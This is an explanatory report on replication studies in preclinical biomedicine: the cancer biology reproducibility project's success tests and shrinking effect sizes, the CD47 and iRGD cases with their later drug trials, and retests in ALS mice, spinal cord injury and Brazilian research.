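Rodgers and Collings (2021) report in *What have we learned?* that the effects in the completed experiments were mostly much smaller than in the original papers. But the team completed only 50 of the 193 experiments it had selected (26%), and those 50 may not be typical of the rest. For illustration, if half of the 50 had succeeded, the success rate for all 193 could be anywhere from 13% (if the other 143 would all have failed) to 87% (if they would all have succeeded). Counting only the 76 experiments that laboratories started, the range would still be 33% to 67%.

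The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but it is hard to tell which way the losses pushed the results. Authors who privately doubted a finding had a reason not to help anyone test it. The team also stopped some experiments because it couldn't reproduce the conditions described in the original paper, and in some of those cases the paper may have been wrong. Both would make the completed experiments look better than the full set. But a team short of money tends to drop slow and expensive experiments, and if the groups that do such work are more careful than average, the completed experiments would look worse than the full set.

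Errington and colleagues emphasize that stopping an experiment doesn't show that the finding is false, because the team might have solved the problem with more money. Stopping doesn't support the finding either, so the claim remains untested. A drug company whose scientists couldn't get a model to work after a year would probably drop the target, and might well count the paper among its failures. The project left unfinished experiments out of its replication rates, so it could have reported a higher rate than Amgen even if both had tested the same papers.

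### Objections to the project

Some scientists worried about the project's effect on their field. In *Nature* in 2013, the cancer biologist Mina Bissell had warned of the risks of a drive for replication. The project's design paper cites her article when it discusses the concern that a low success rate would damage the reputation of cancer research, and argues that it would be much worse for the field to have a low rate and not know it.

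Laboratories for hire might also lack the skill to repeat delicate work. The team answered that the network contained more than 900 laboratories, so it could match each experiment to specialists, and that these laboratories had less reason than an academic rival to hope for a particular result. The team also excluded experiments for which it could find no suitable laboratory. This answer is reasonable for standard techniques, which made up most of the list, but less convincing where a method depends on years of practice in one laboratory.

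The reviewers of the paper on the project's difficulties had more basic doubts, which *eLife* published alongside it. They pointed out that replications can cover only a small part of the literature. They also questioned the team's apparent assumptions that scientists would lose confidence in a finding when a replication failed, and that failures during ordinary research would go unpublished or be ignored. Errington and colleagues replied that only a small share of papers strongly influences research funding, so a few well-chosen replications could do a lot of good. They agreed that a single failed replication doesn't refute a finding.

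Other scientists had built on some of the papers Amgen couldn't confirm, but hadn't tested the findings themselves. This supports the team's position on ordinary failures. But the reviewers had a point about how scientists respond to a failed replication, as one of the project's studies illustrates.

A 2012 paper in *Nature* reported that cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a cancer that mostly affects children and young adults, are sensitive to PARP inhibitors, drugs that interfere with DNA repair. The team couldn't get all of the original cell lines, so it proposed to use others from the same disease. The plan's reviewers asked for several improvements, such as a check that all the cells were dividing when they received the drug, but raised no concerns about the substitute cell lines.

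When the replication didn't produce a statistically significant result, the reviewers argued that the different cell lines could be the reason. They also suggested that the timing of one experiment might have hidden the effect, although the original researchers had used the same timing. They asked the team to label the result "inconclusive". The team discussed the cell lines as a possible explanation but refused to use the label, because nobody had tested that explanation.

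The reviewers may have been right about the cell lines, but they had accepted the experiment as a fair test before they knew the result. If the drugs work only on some Ewing's sarcoma cell lines, a company hoping to treat the disease would want to know that too. Amgen's disputes with authors stayed private, but *eLife* published the reviewers' comments on the sarcoma study and the team's replies, so anyone can judge the argument.

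## What the completed cancer replications found, and how to count a success

The Reproducibility Project finished 50 of its 193 planned experiments. These measured 158 effects, since one experiment often tests several things, such as whether a drug shrinks tumours and whether it lengthens survival. The original researchers had reported a positive result for 136 of the effects, meaning that they thought the treatment or gene made a difference. They had reported a null result, meaning no meaningful difference, for the other 22.

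Errington and colleagues compared the original results with the replication results in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*. Most of the positive effects were in the same direction in the replications but much smaller. Overall, the team counted 46% of the effects it could score as replicated, though that figure depends heavily on what counts as a success.

### Seven ways to compare two results

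Researchers have no agreed test for whether a replication succeeded, so the team used seven different tests. The protein Q example shows how the tests can disagree. The university team found a gap of 250 cubic millimetres between its two groups of eight mice, an effect size of 1.25. Suppose a second team repeats the experiment with twelve mice per group and finds a gap of 70 cubic millimetres, an effect size of 0.35.

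Several of the tests use a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with a result. The university team's interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.3, and the second team's runs from about −0.5 to 1.2. Another test uses a prediction interval, the range in which a second result should fall 95% of the time if both teams are measuring the same true effect. The last column gives the project's results for positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers.

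| Test | Would the Q replication pass? | Project's positive effects that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The replication's effect is in the same direction | Yes | 80 of 101 (79%) |
| It is in the same direction and statistically significant | No (p = 0.40) | 42 of 97 (43%) |
| The original effect is inside the replication's confidence interval | No | 17 of 97 (18%) |
| The replication's effect is inside the original's confidence interval | Yes | 42 of 97 (43%) |
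| The replication's effect is inside the prediction interval | Yes | 56 of 97 (58%) |
| The replication's effect is at least as large as the original | No | 3 of 97 (3%) |
| The two results combined are statistically significant | Yes (p = 0.04) | 60 of 97 (62%) |

These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If every original effect had been noise, about half of the replications would still have pointed in the same direction as the original, so 79% is less impressive than it looks. If the original effects had all been accurate, about half of the replications would have found an effect at least as large as the original, but only 3% did.

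Errington and colleagues calculated that if the original results were right, about 87% of the replications should have been statistically significant in the same direction. Only 43% were, with a margin of error from 25% to 62%. Of the 97 effects, 48 were not significant and 7 were significant in the opposite direction. The weakness of this test is its sharp cutoff, since a p-value of 0.049 passes and 0.051 fails.

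The original result fell inside the replication's confidence interval in 18% of cases, while the replication's result fell inside the original's interval in 43%. The first rate was lower because the replications were usually larger than the original experiments, which made their intervals narrower. A 100% pass rate isn't realistic on either test. Even if both Q teams were measuring the same true effect, the university team's result would fall inside the second team's interval only about four times in five.

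Combining the two results makes sense if both are unbiased. But if the university team published its result only because the gap was large, the combined estimate will also be too large. The Q replication passes the combined test mainly because of the original data.

For an overall figure, the team used only the five tests that also work for null results, leaving out those about direction and relative size. An effect counted as replicated if it passed at least three of the five. By this standard, 39 of 97 positive effects (40%) and 12 of 15 null effects (80%) replicated, for a total of 51 of 112 (46%). The null effects were easier to replicate because a small experiment that finds nothing can easily find nothing a second time.

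The standard isn't especially strict. The imaginary Q replication passes three of the five tests, so it would count as a success even though its effect is less than a third of the original and could easily be zero. Only 13 of the 97 positive effects passed all five tests, and 21 failed all five.

The count also gives more weight to experiments that measured many effects, and some measured as many as 13. When the team combined the positive effects within each experiment, 8 of 33 experiments (24%) passed at least three tests, and when it combined them within each paper, 6 of 19 papers (32%) did. Errington and colleagues describe their results as similar at every level, which is true of most of the individual tests but less true of the overall count.

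Effects that the original papers had shown only as a picture did no worse in the project than the rest, although Begley and Ellis had complained about papers that relied on a single picture of a result. The team could test 22 of the positive picture-only effects for significance, and 14 (64%) were significant in the replication. The sample is small, and scientists may be more likely to rely on a picture when an effect is too obvious to need measuring.

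### How much smaller the effects were

The median effect size was 2.96 in the original experiments and 0.43 in the replications, which is about 85% smaller.

In the Q experiment, where the standard deviation was 200 cubic millimetres, an effect of 2.96 would be a gap of about 590, so tumours that average 600 with Q would almost disappear without it. An effect of 0.43 would be a gap of 86, which is hard to notice among tumours that vary this much. A team that wanted 80% power would need three or four mice per group to detect the larger effect and about 85 per group to detect the smaller one.

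Part of the difference may arise because small experiments tend to overstate effects. The median original experiment had only eight samples for each effect. If a team divides eight samples equally between two groups, the observed gap must be at least 1.73 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.43 standard deviations, the team can get a significant result only by overestimating it at least fourfold. The project's estimates didn't have this problem, because the project didn't need significant results to publish.

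The original results were still somewhat informative, because effects that were larger in the original papers tended to be larger in the replications, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But cancer biology seems to have replicated less well than psychology. Errington and colleagues cite a review of 307 psychology replications in which 64% were significant in the same direction and the effects were 68% as large as the originals.

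### Why a vague result is hard to contradict

The prediction-interval test is kinder to imprecise original experiments than to precise ones. The interval is approximately

original effect ± 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the original and the replication, which measure how much each estimate would vary by chance. For Q they are about 0.55 and 0.41, so the interval runs from −0.1 to 2.6. A second team could find no difference at all between its groups and still pass.

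If the university team had used 40 mice per group instead of 8 and found the same effect, its standard error would be about 0.24 and the interval would run from 0.3 to 2.2. A second team that found no difference would then contradict the original result, so the university team would have made its claim easier to refute by doing better work.

If each pair of experiments had measured the same true effect, about 95% of the replications should have fallen inside their prediction intervals. In the project, only 58% did, even though many of the original experiments were so small that their intervals covered almost anything. So the 58% probably makes the original papers look better than they were.

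### Why animal experiments did worse

Only 3 of 25 positive effects in animals (12%) were again significant in the same direction, compared with 39 of 72 (54%) in experiments without animals, which mostly used cells. This is bad news for drug companies, which often start trials in people based on promising results in animals.

Errington and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the size of the original effects:

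| | Median original effect | Median replication effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal experiments | 1.61 | 0.25 | 84% |
| Other experiments | 3.65 | 0.79 | 78% |

Both kinds of effect shrank by a similar proportion, but the animal effects started smaller and so ended closer to zero. For 80% power, a team would need about 25 samples per group to detect an effect of 0.79, but about 250 animals per group to detect an effect of 0.25. The median animal replication had 15 animals in total.

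This explains why the animal replications so rarely reached significance, but it doesn't show that the effects were real. Only 17 of the 27 animal effects were in the same direction as the originals. If all 27 had been independent and pure noise, at least 17 would have matched the original direction about one time in eight.

Poor methods might also have contributed. Of the 15 original animal experiments, one reported randomization, and none reported blinding or calculating in advance how many animals it needed. The replications calculated this number for all 15 and reported randomization for 13, but blinding for only 5. Begley had put the lack of blinding first on his list of red flags, but the project couldn't test whether he was right because it had no blinded original experiments for comparison.

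### Could the replications have been wrong?

The replications were small too, with a median of 12 samples per effect, so they would often have missed effects much smaller than the originals. Errington and colleagues reply that if many replications had narrowly missed real effects, their p-values would tend to bunch just above 0.05. Instead, the p-values were spread roughly as they would be if there were no effects. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because very small true effects would produce almost the same pattern.

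Even if it is correct, the objection is a weak defense of the original effect sizes. Small replications have wide confidence intervals, which should make the original effects more likely to fall inside them, but 80 of the 97 fell outside.

*The challenges of replication* (2017), an *eLife* editorial published with the first five results, points out that if a team repeats three experiments from a sound paper and each has an 80% chance of success, all three will succeed only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). It would therefore be unfair to call a paper irreproducible because one experiment failed. The 46% figure avoids this problem because the replication project scored each effect separately.

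Some differences between laboratories are unavoidable, including the temperature of the mouse room, the bacteria in the animals' guts and genetic changes in cells that have been dividing for years. Errington and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that true effects vary somewhat between laboratories. The share of replications inside the prediction interval rose from 58% to 65%, and the share they expected to be significant fell only from 87% to 85%. However, they took the amount of variation from earlier multi-site replication projects, and nobody has measured it directly for experiments like these.

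If the differences had been random, some replications should have found larger effects than the original papers, but almost none did. In some cases, the original team may have adjusted its conditions until the effect was as large as possible, so that any change would weaken it. A drug company would then have to expect a weaker effect in patients as well.

The team also looked for signs that the hired laboratories had lacked the necessary skill, or that the original authors' help had made a difference. It tested five factors that might predict success:

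- whether the experiment used animals
- whether a contract research company took part
- whether a shared facility at an academic institution took part
- whether the original authors shared materials
- how helpful the original authors were when the team asked about methods

None of the five factors had a consistent, significant association with success. If unskilled laboratories or uncooperative authors were the main reason for the failures, at least one of these factors should probably have mattered. But the sample was small and some of the factors were closely related, so the analysis could have missed a moderate influence. It also covered only experiments that the team completed.

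A more serious problem was that the laboratories had to follow their accepted plans. The *eLife* editorial points out that when control tumours grew too fast or too slowly to give a clear result, an academic laboratory would have changed the number of cells and tried again. The replicating laboratories generally couldn't do this. Amgen, which needed to know whether a target was real, could repeat an experiment dozens of times. The replication project's rules kept scientists from adjusting an experiment until they got the answer they wanted, but also kept them from fixing one that had gone wrong.

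The project tested most effects only once. Errington and colleagues chose to learn a little about many findings rather than a lot about a few, and write that they reached a "definitive understanding of precisely zero of the original findings". A single replication can easily be wrong about one claim, but chance errors are much less likely to make 94 out of 97 effects smaller.

### Real effects that nobody pursued

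The project tested only papers that had already attracted attention. Kane and Kimmelman argue in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* that this leaves out half of the problem. They compare preclinical research to a diagnostic test for treatment ideas, which can be wrong in two ways: it can support ideas that are wrong, or lead scientists to drop ideas that are right. The project measured only the first kind of error. Its 22 null effects don't make up for this, because they came from papers that mostly reported positive results.

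Kane and Kimmelman estimated the share of recommended ideas that were right from the 17 Replication Studies that *eLife* published. According to the journal's editors, five reproduced important parts of the original paper, six had mixed results, four failed and two were impossible to interpret. Counting half of the mixed results as successes gives 8 out of 17, or 47%. Dividing the same 8 by all 50 papers originally planned gives 16%, which Kane and Kimmelman treat as a lower bound, since it assumes that every unfinished replication would have failed.

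To work out how well the "test" performs, they also had to assume that 10% of all ideas are right and that 99% of rejected ideas are wrong. With the 47% estimate, preclinical research then misses only 8% of the right ideas. But the 99% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If 95% of rejected ideas were wrong, preclinical research would miss 44% of the right ones.

This could matter more than the false alarms. A company can catch a false alarm by repeating the experiment, and clinical trials will catch many of the rest. But once scientists drop a good idea, no later stage will recover it, and they have little reason to repeat an experiment that found nothing. Kane and Kimmelman expect the harm to be greatest in poorly funded areas such as childhood cancers, where other laboratories are less likely to be working on the same idea. They also warn that if stricter standards required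 many more animals for every experiment, scientists could test fewer ideas.

Bayer and Amgen repeated findings that looked promising and had no commercial reason to repeat hopeless ones, so drug companies' checks correct only one of the two errors.

### CD47 and magrolimab

Two of the first five replications concerned treatments that companies later tested in patients. Those trials don't settle whether the original studies or the replications were right, because they tested something different.

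CD47 is a protein on the surface of cells that helps stop macrophages, a type of immune cell, from eating those cells. Many cancer cells carry large amounts of it. In 2012, Willingham and colleagues reported that antibodies that block CD47 slowed the growth of solid tumours. In one experiment, breast tumours in treated mice weighed an average of 0.012 grams, compared with 0.144 grams in the controls.

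Horrigan and Iorns (2017), in *Replication Study*, repeated this experiment with cells and antibody from the original laboratory at Stanford University. The treated tumours were heavier than the controls, at 0.163 grams against 0.075, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). Three tumours had shrunk on their own during the experiment, and leaving them out didn't make the difference significant. Another research group had already avoided this cell line because its tumours so often disappear without treatment. The antibody did have a biological effect, as the treated mice became anaemic, which the original researchers had also seen. The *eLife* editorial called the tumour result uninterpretable, though it counts as a failure by the significance test.

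Gilead, an American drug company, tested a CD47 antibody called magrolimab in three phase 3 trials, and its own summary reports a higher risk of death with the drug in all three. One of them, ENHANCE, included 539 patients with myelodysplastic syndromes, disorders in which the bone marrow doesn't make enough healthy blood cells. All received azacitidine, a standard drug, with either magrolimab or a placebo. In the magrolimab group 138 patients died, compared with 124 in the placebo group. According to BioSpace's *Gilead's Magrolimab Ineffective, Linked to Increase Risk of Death in MDS Patients*, the risk of death was about 20% higher with magrolimab, but this difference was not statistically significant. The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial Finds No Benefit for Magrolimab Combination in Higher-Risk MDS* reported in July 2026 that the complete remission rate was 21.3% with magrolimab and 23.6%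 without it.

The other two trials were in acute myeloid leukaemia. *The ENHANCE-3 study* had enrolled 378 patients when Gilead stopped it. Respiratory failure and infections caused most of the extra deaths, according to OncLive's *Gilead Discontinues Phase 3 ENHANCE-3 Trial of Magrolimab Plus Venetoclax/Azacitidine in AML*. The US Food and Drug Administration then halted all studies of magrolimab in both diseases.

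These trials don't show that the 2012 result was wrong, because they tested magrolimab with other drugs in blood cancers, and the paper was about solid tumours. When the FDA acted, magrolimab was also in earlier-stage trials for several solid tumours, and Targeted Oncology's *FDA Halts Clinical Studies of Magrolimab in AML, MDS* reported that their safety would be reviewed. A drug can also attack tumours and still be too dangerous to use. Healthy cells carry CD47 too, and *Therapeutic targeting of tumour-associated macrophage receptors*, a review article, describes redesigned antibodies, and drugs that act on CD47's partner protein instead, both meant to cause less harm.

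In any case, a failed trial is weak evidence about the laboratory work behind it. Kane and Kimmelman note that as many as 19 in 20 cancer drugs that enter clinical development are never approved. Suppose drugs based on true findings fail 90% of the time and drugs based on false ones always fail. A failure would then lower the odds that the finding was true by only a tenth. The replication can't explain the trial results either, because an experiment in which tumours shrink without treatment is a poor test of whether the treatment works.

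### iRGD and certepetide

Many cancer drugs pass poorly from the bloodstream into tumours. In 2010, Sugahara and colleagues, including the cancer biologist Erkki Ruoslahti, reported that a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) called iRGD could help. When they injected it into mice along with the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin, about seven times as much of the drug accumulated in prostate tumours.

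Mantis, Kandela and colleagues (2017), in *Replication Study*, found no increase in the amount of doxorubicin in mouse tumours when the mice also received the peptide iRGD. Those tumours contained 0.86 times as much doxorubicin as tumours in mice given doxorubicin alone, a difference well within chance. The peptide did not make the drug more effective either. Tumours weighed an average of 0.67 grams with iRGD and 0.72 grams without it, compared with about 0.35 and 0.82 grams in the original study.

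This is also an example of an imprecise original result. The original effect size for drug uptake was 7.41, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 14.38, so the data were compatible with anything from a fairly ordinary effect to an enormous one. The replication had only four mice in each group, and its interval ran from −1.70 to 1.11. The two results conflict on a sevenfold increase, but both could be consistent with an effect size of about 1.

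Ruoslahti strongly disagreed with the replication, asking whether "three generations of postdocs in my lab fooled themselves" (Bio-IT World, *Reproducibility Project Dismisses Landmark Cancer Studies Without Investigation*, 2017). He also said that at least a dozen other laboratories had replicated the original finding (BioPharm International, *Reproducibility Project Only Partially Able to Validate Findings of Prominent Cancer Studies*, 2017).

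Other groups have published positive results. Mantis and colleagues cite a study that found that iRGD increased the uptake of doxorubicin in liver tumours in mice. *Gemcitabine Peptide-Based Conjugates and Their Application in Targeted Tumor Therapy* describes another study that combined iRGD with the drug gemcitabine in mice with pancreatic tumours. The combination worked better in tumours with more neuropilin-1, one of the proteins that iRGD attaches to. The effect might therefore vary between tumours depending on how much neuropilin-1 they have, although the replication used the same prostate cancer cells as the original paper.

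A dozen successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many laboratories tried and failed. Bayer's scientists found that the number of groups publishing on a target didn't predict whether Bayer's own experiments would agree with the published results. But one replication with four mice per group isn't enough to outweigh the dozen successes. Mantis and colleagues list differences in peptide synthesis among the possible reasons for their result.

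Lisata Therapeutics has since tested iRGD in patients under the name certepetide. Its phase 2 trial, ASCEND, added certepetide or a placebo to standard chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer that had spread. The results for its two patient cohorts, A and B, come from OncLive (2025) and OncLive's *Certepetide Plus Chemotherapy Shows ORR, PFS Benefits Over Placebo in Metastatic PDAC*. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and a hazard ratio below 1 favours certepetide.

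| | Median progression-free survival with certepetide | With placebo | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort A | 5.5 months | 5.5 months | 0.96 (0.60–1.53) |
| Cohort B | 7.5 months | 4.7 months | 0.60 (0.34–1.07) |

Cohort B looks more promising, but it had only 63 patients and the difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.08). Part of the difference may have arisen because the placebo group happened to do unusually badly. After six months, 25% of the placebo patients in cohort B were alive without their cancer having grown, compared with 41% in cohort A.

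Lisata emphasized other results from cohort A. Median overall survival was 12.68 months with certepetide and 9.72 with placebo, according to MedPath's *Certepetide Shows Promise in Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer*, though OncLive gives 12.42 for the certepetide group. Lisata also reported, in a statement republished by 1stOncology, that tumours disappeared completely in 4 of 65 patients given certepetide and none of the 28 given placebo. The difference could be due to chance. If certepetide did nothing and four patients were going to respond anyway, all four would be in the larger group about 23% of the time. Lisata said it planned to move to phase 3 in early 2026.

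A successful phase 3 trial would be good evidence that certepetide helps people with pancreatic cancer. It wouldn't show that iRGD increases the uptake of doxorubicin sevenfold in mouse prostate tumours, because ASCEND used different drugs for a different cancer and its main results concern survival rather than drug uptake. A failed trial wouldn't show that the replication was right, since the extra drug a peptide carries into a tumour might not be enough to help the patient. To settle the disagreement about the mice, several laboratories would have to repeat the uptake experiment with many more animals and with peptide from the same batch.

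## Replications by charities, public programmes and a national network

Bayer and Amgen tested whether findings were good enough to build drugs on, so their low success rates might reflect how companies test findings as much as the findings themselves. If groups with no drug to sell also get low rates, the problem is more likely to lie in the published research. Three such programmes have repeated published work on motor neurone disease, on spinal cord injury and across Brazilian biomedical research. They can't give a rate for cancer biology, but they can show whether low rates also occur outside drug companies.

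### Mice with motor neurone disease

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. The standard mouse model carries 23 copies of a faulty human gene, *SOD1*, that causes some inherited cases. The mice become paralysed and die young, so researchers test a drug by checking whether treated mice live longer.

By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that extended these animals' lives, but only one of the treatments, riluzole, had also helped patients. Scott and colleagues (2008), in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model of ALS*, set out to learn why. They worked at the ALS Therapy Development Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Massachusetts, and used records of 5,429 mice from its earlier studies to work out what, apart from a drug, could make one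 group of mice outlive another. Four problems stand out:

- Small groups: suppose that untreated mice live 130 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days. If a team gives a useless drug to ten mice and compares them with ten others, the treated mice will live at least 5% longer about 7% of the time. With 24 mice per group, this happens about 1% of the time.
- Litter: mice from the same litter tend to die at similar ages, so a team that puts whole litters into one group has less independent evidence than it thinks. If each group of ten came from just two litters, and litter explained 30% of the variation in lifespan, the 7% would rise to 16%.
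- Sex: females with the faulty gene live slightly longer than males, so a drug can seem to work because the treated group has more females.
- Gene copy number: mice sometimes lose copies of the gene during breeding, which makes their disease milder. A single mouse that survived 65 extra days would raise the average for a group of ten by 5%.

A laboratory can avoid most of this by using larger groups, splitting each litter between them, balancing the sexes and checking the gene for lost copies. Such losses may also be rare. *Optimised and Rapid Pre-clinical Screening in the SOD1G93A Transgenic Mouse Model* describes six drug studies over two years. In that time, the researchers found lost copies twice in their breeding colony and never in the test mice.

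With these precautions, ALS TDI retested eight of the published treatments, including minocycline, creatine and celecoxib. None significantly extended the animals' lives, according to *Power and Control*, the institute's later account. By then it had tested 70 drugs in 221 experiments on more than 18,000 mice without finding a significant effect.

The total had passed 100 by the time Perrin (2014), the institute's chief scientific officer, described the results of human trials in *Make mouse studies work*. About a dozen treatments had reached patients over the previous decade, all after slowing the disease in an established animal model. All but one failed, and that one extended survival only marginally. Scientific American's *Misleading Mouse Studies Waste Medical Resources* reports that eight of the drugs that failed in patients had also failed the institute's retests. Perrin complained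 that some patients had used their only chance to join a trial by enrolling in one for a drug with little evidence behind it.

The match between the retests and the trials is weak evidence that the mice predict how patients respond. Almost every ALS drug fails in patients and almost every drug failed the retests, so the two would usually agree anyway. Riluzole, one of the eight treatments in the 2008 retests, failed in the mice although it helps patients. The retests are good evidence that the earlier mouse results were wrong, but not that the drugs couldn't work in people.

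The institute's results don't provide a replication rate either. Perrin wrote only that many of the 100 or so drugs had been reported to work in the same mice, and most of the institute's results were unpublished. Evidently, failed replications also stay private for reasons other than commercial secrecy.

### Spinal cord injury

In 2003 the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke launched Facilities of Research Excellence – Spinal Cord Injury (FORE-SCI), which paid for scientists to repeat notable studies in which a treatment had helped animals recover from a damaged spinal cord. The institute was worried because many animal studies reported progress but patients still had few treatments. According to Lemmon's *Replication Studies and The Miami Project*, the work took place at Ohio State University, the University of Miami and the University of California, Irvine.

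Steward and colleagues (2012) reviewed the results in *Replication and reproducibility in spinal cord injury research*. *When should researchers cite study differences in response to a failure to replicate?* gives their count for 12 attempts as six failures, two partial replications, one mixed result, one inconclusive result and two successes. In one of the successes, the effect was smaller than in the original study, and in the other, the scientists got the result only after discovering a mismatch with the original experiment. *Therapeutic repair for spinal cord injury* counts only one full replication, perhaps because it excludes one of these two.

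Two out of 12 is 17%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 45%.

Some of the replications may have failed for an innocent reason, a change of anaesthetic or painkiller. A university's animal welfare committee can forbid the drug that the original team used, and a different one might change how well the animals recover. *Pain and Laboratory Animals* quotes the programme as asking in reply whether a treatment that depends on the choice of anaesthetic can be considered robust. Amgen had set much the same standard when it tested findings in additional models. People with spinal injuries receive many different drugs, so a treatment that works with only one anaesthetic would be of little use to them.

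### Ordinary papers from Brazil

The ALS institute and FORE-SCI both started from fields where treatments kept failing in patients, so they may have tested unusually unreliable literatures. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), took its experiments from ordinary papers instead. It searched for articles published between 1998 and 2017, with at least half of their authors in Brazil, that used one of three common methods:

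- The MTT assay estimates how many cells in a dish are alive, using a chemical that changes colour in living cells.
- RT-PCR measures how active a gene is by copying and counting the messages that cells make from it.
- The elevated plus maze is a raised, cross-shaped platform with two walled arms and two open ones. Anxious rats and mice spend less time in the open arms.

The team took from each article the first statistically significant comparison that fitted its criteria. It skipped experiments whose materials cost more than about $1,300 or that needed skills the volunteer laboratories lacked, so the sample leans towards cheap, simple work. It selected 20 experiments for each method and assigned each experiment to three laboratories, for a total of 180 replications.

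The laboratories didn't know who the original researchers were or what they had found. Each received the published method, filled in the missing details itself and registered a plan before starting. The team contacted the original researchers but didn't use their answers in the plans, because it wanted to know how often scientists could repeat a finding from the paper alone. It also aimed for 95% statistical power in every replication.

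The Serrapilheira Institute, a Brazilian charitable funder, paid for the project. eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the coordinators, gives the budget as about $208,000, or roughly $1,450 per replication carried out, though the laboratories provided their own staff and equipment. The cancer project spent about $30,500 per completed experiment.

The laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 replications. A committee that couldn't see the results then excluded 53 of them (37%):

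| Reason for exclusion | Replications |
|---|---|
| Departures from the plan | 18 |
| Wrong experimental unit, such as treating repeat measurements as separate experiments | 12 |
| Too few samples | 9 |
| Poor documentation | 6 |
| Results impossible to interpret | 2 |
| Several of these | 6 |

This left 90 replications of 45 experiments. Putting the excluded replications back in barely changes the success rates, so the exclusions don't explain the results. But they may reflect how ordinary laboratories work. The volunteers came from institutions similar to those that produced the original papers, and 95% of the replications departed from their registered plans in some way.

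The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative used five tests of success:

| Test | Experiments that passed |
|---|---|
| The original effect is inside the prediction interval of the combined replications | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| The combined replications are inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| The combined replications are statistically significant in the same direction | 9 of 45 (20%) |
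| At least half of the individual replications are significant in the same direction | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| At least half of the laboratories judged the result replicated | 19 of 45 (42%) |

Only 12 of the 45 experiments (27%) passed at least half of the tests that applied to them. The team recalculated this rate for every combination of tests, exclusions and statistical methods it considered reasonable. The resulting rates ranged from 0% to 78%, but half were between 19% and 33%.

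Effects were smaller in the replications for 41 of the 45 experiments. The median difference between the two groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications. (According to the paper's abstract, the ratios between group averages were 58% lower in the replications, but the factor of 1.71 in its results works out at 42% lower.) Some shrinkage was inevitable, because the team had chosen only significant results to replicate.

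Measurements in the replications varied much more than in the original experiments, especially in the RT-PCR experiments, so many replications had less power than planned. Among the 35 that still had adequate power, only 26% were significant in the same direction as the original, compared with 20% overall. The team suspects that some of the original papers understated their variability, for example by mislabelling error bars or by measuring one sample several times and counting each measurement as a new experiment.

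Most of the experiments were repeated in several laboratories, so the team could check whether variation between laboratories alone explained the failures. If it did, the original result should have differed from the replications about as much as the replications differed from one another. It differed more, by a median factor of 1.21, so something about the published results, such as selective reporting, seems to have contributed. But the factor isn't large, and laboratories with no reason to prefer a particular answer still often disagreed. An industrial scientist who fails once to repeat a finding should therefore consider variation between laboratories before blaming the paper.

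The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative also had a little evidence on Begley's claim that a lack of blinding is a warning sign. In 14 maze experiments, effects shrank more when the original researchers had used more precautions such as blinding and randomization, the opposite of what his claim predicts. The team thinks this was probably chance, and with only 14 experiments it could easily have been.

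*eLife* published this version in July 2026 with its reviewers' assessment. The reviewers called the study important and its evidence convincing, but asked for a clearer presentation and a fuller discussion. One objected that repeating a single experiment from each paper does little to settle the scientific questions in any field. The team agreed, and replied that it had wanted to measure replicability rather than correct particular claims.

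Another reviewer was concerned about errors in the data. After posting a first draft, the team had found mistakes in how it compiled the results and revised the data for 26 of the 143 replications. The interview in eLife predates these corrections, so it gives a range of 15% to 45% instead of 20% to 44%. Each laboratory had supposedly checked its own results, but some apparently did so carelessly. Bayer and Amgen could have made similar mistakes, and nobody outside the companies could have found them.

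### Which rates can be compared

| Programme | Who ran it | Choice of findings | What counted as success | Rate | Public data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer | Company scientists | Findings behind its own drug projects | Complete agreement with Bayer's data | 14 of 67 projects (21%) | No |
| Amgen | Company scientists | Strikingly new findings, mostly in cancer | Robust enough to drive a drug programme | 6 of 53 papers (11%) | No |
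| Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology | Two research organizations, with hired laboratories | Highly cited cancer papers from 2010–2012 | At least three of five statistical tests | 51 of 112 effects (46%) | Yes |
| ALS Therapy Development Institute | Non-profit laboratory | Treatments reported to work in the same mice | Significantly longer survival | 0 of 8 treatments | Results for the eight published, most others not |
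| FORE-SCI | Three US universities, with public money | Notable spinal cord injury studies | Judged a successful replication in the programme's review | 2 of 12 studies (17%) | Results published as papers |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | 56 Brazilian laboratories | Ordinary papers using three common methods | Five separate tests | 20–44% of experiments | Yes |

Amgen's 11% and the cancer project's 46% count different things, so the 35-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of commercial testing or of Amgen's choice of papers. Amgen gave each paper one verdict and could fail a paper whose effect was real but too narrow. The cancer project scored several effects per paper, included null results and left out experiments it never finished.

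The cancer project's success rate for positive effects depends heavily on how success is defined. If an effect had to pass all five tests instead of three, the rate would fall to 13%, close to Amgen's, on the same data. Neither the 35-point gap nor the closer match under the stricter rule shows whether the project and Amgen would have reached the same conclusions about the same papers.

The cancer project and the Brazilian one are easier to compare because they share some tests. One is whether the replication found a significant effect in the same direction as the original. The cancer project's positive effects passed this test 43% of the time, and the Brazilian experiments 20%. Allowing for chance, the ranges overlap, at roughly 25% to 62% and 11% to 34%. The projects also differed in subject, laboratories and whether the original authors helped. Still, the result counts somewhat against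 Gorski's argument that the most prestigious journals publish the most tentative work. If that were the main reason for failed replications, ordinary papers should have done better than famous ones, and the Brazilian papers did not.

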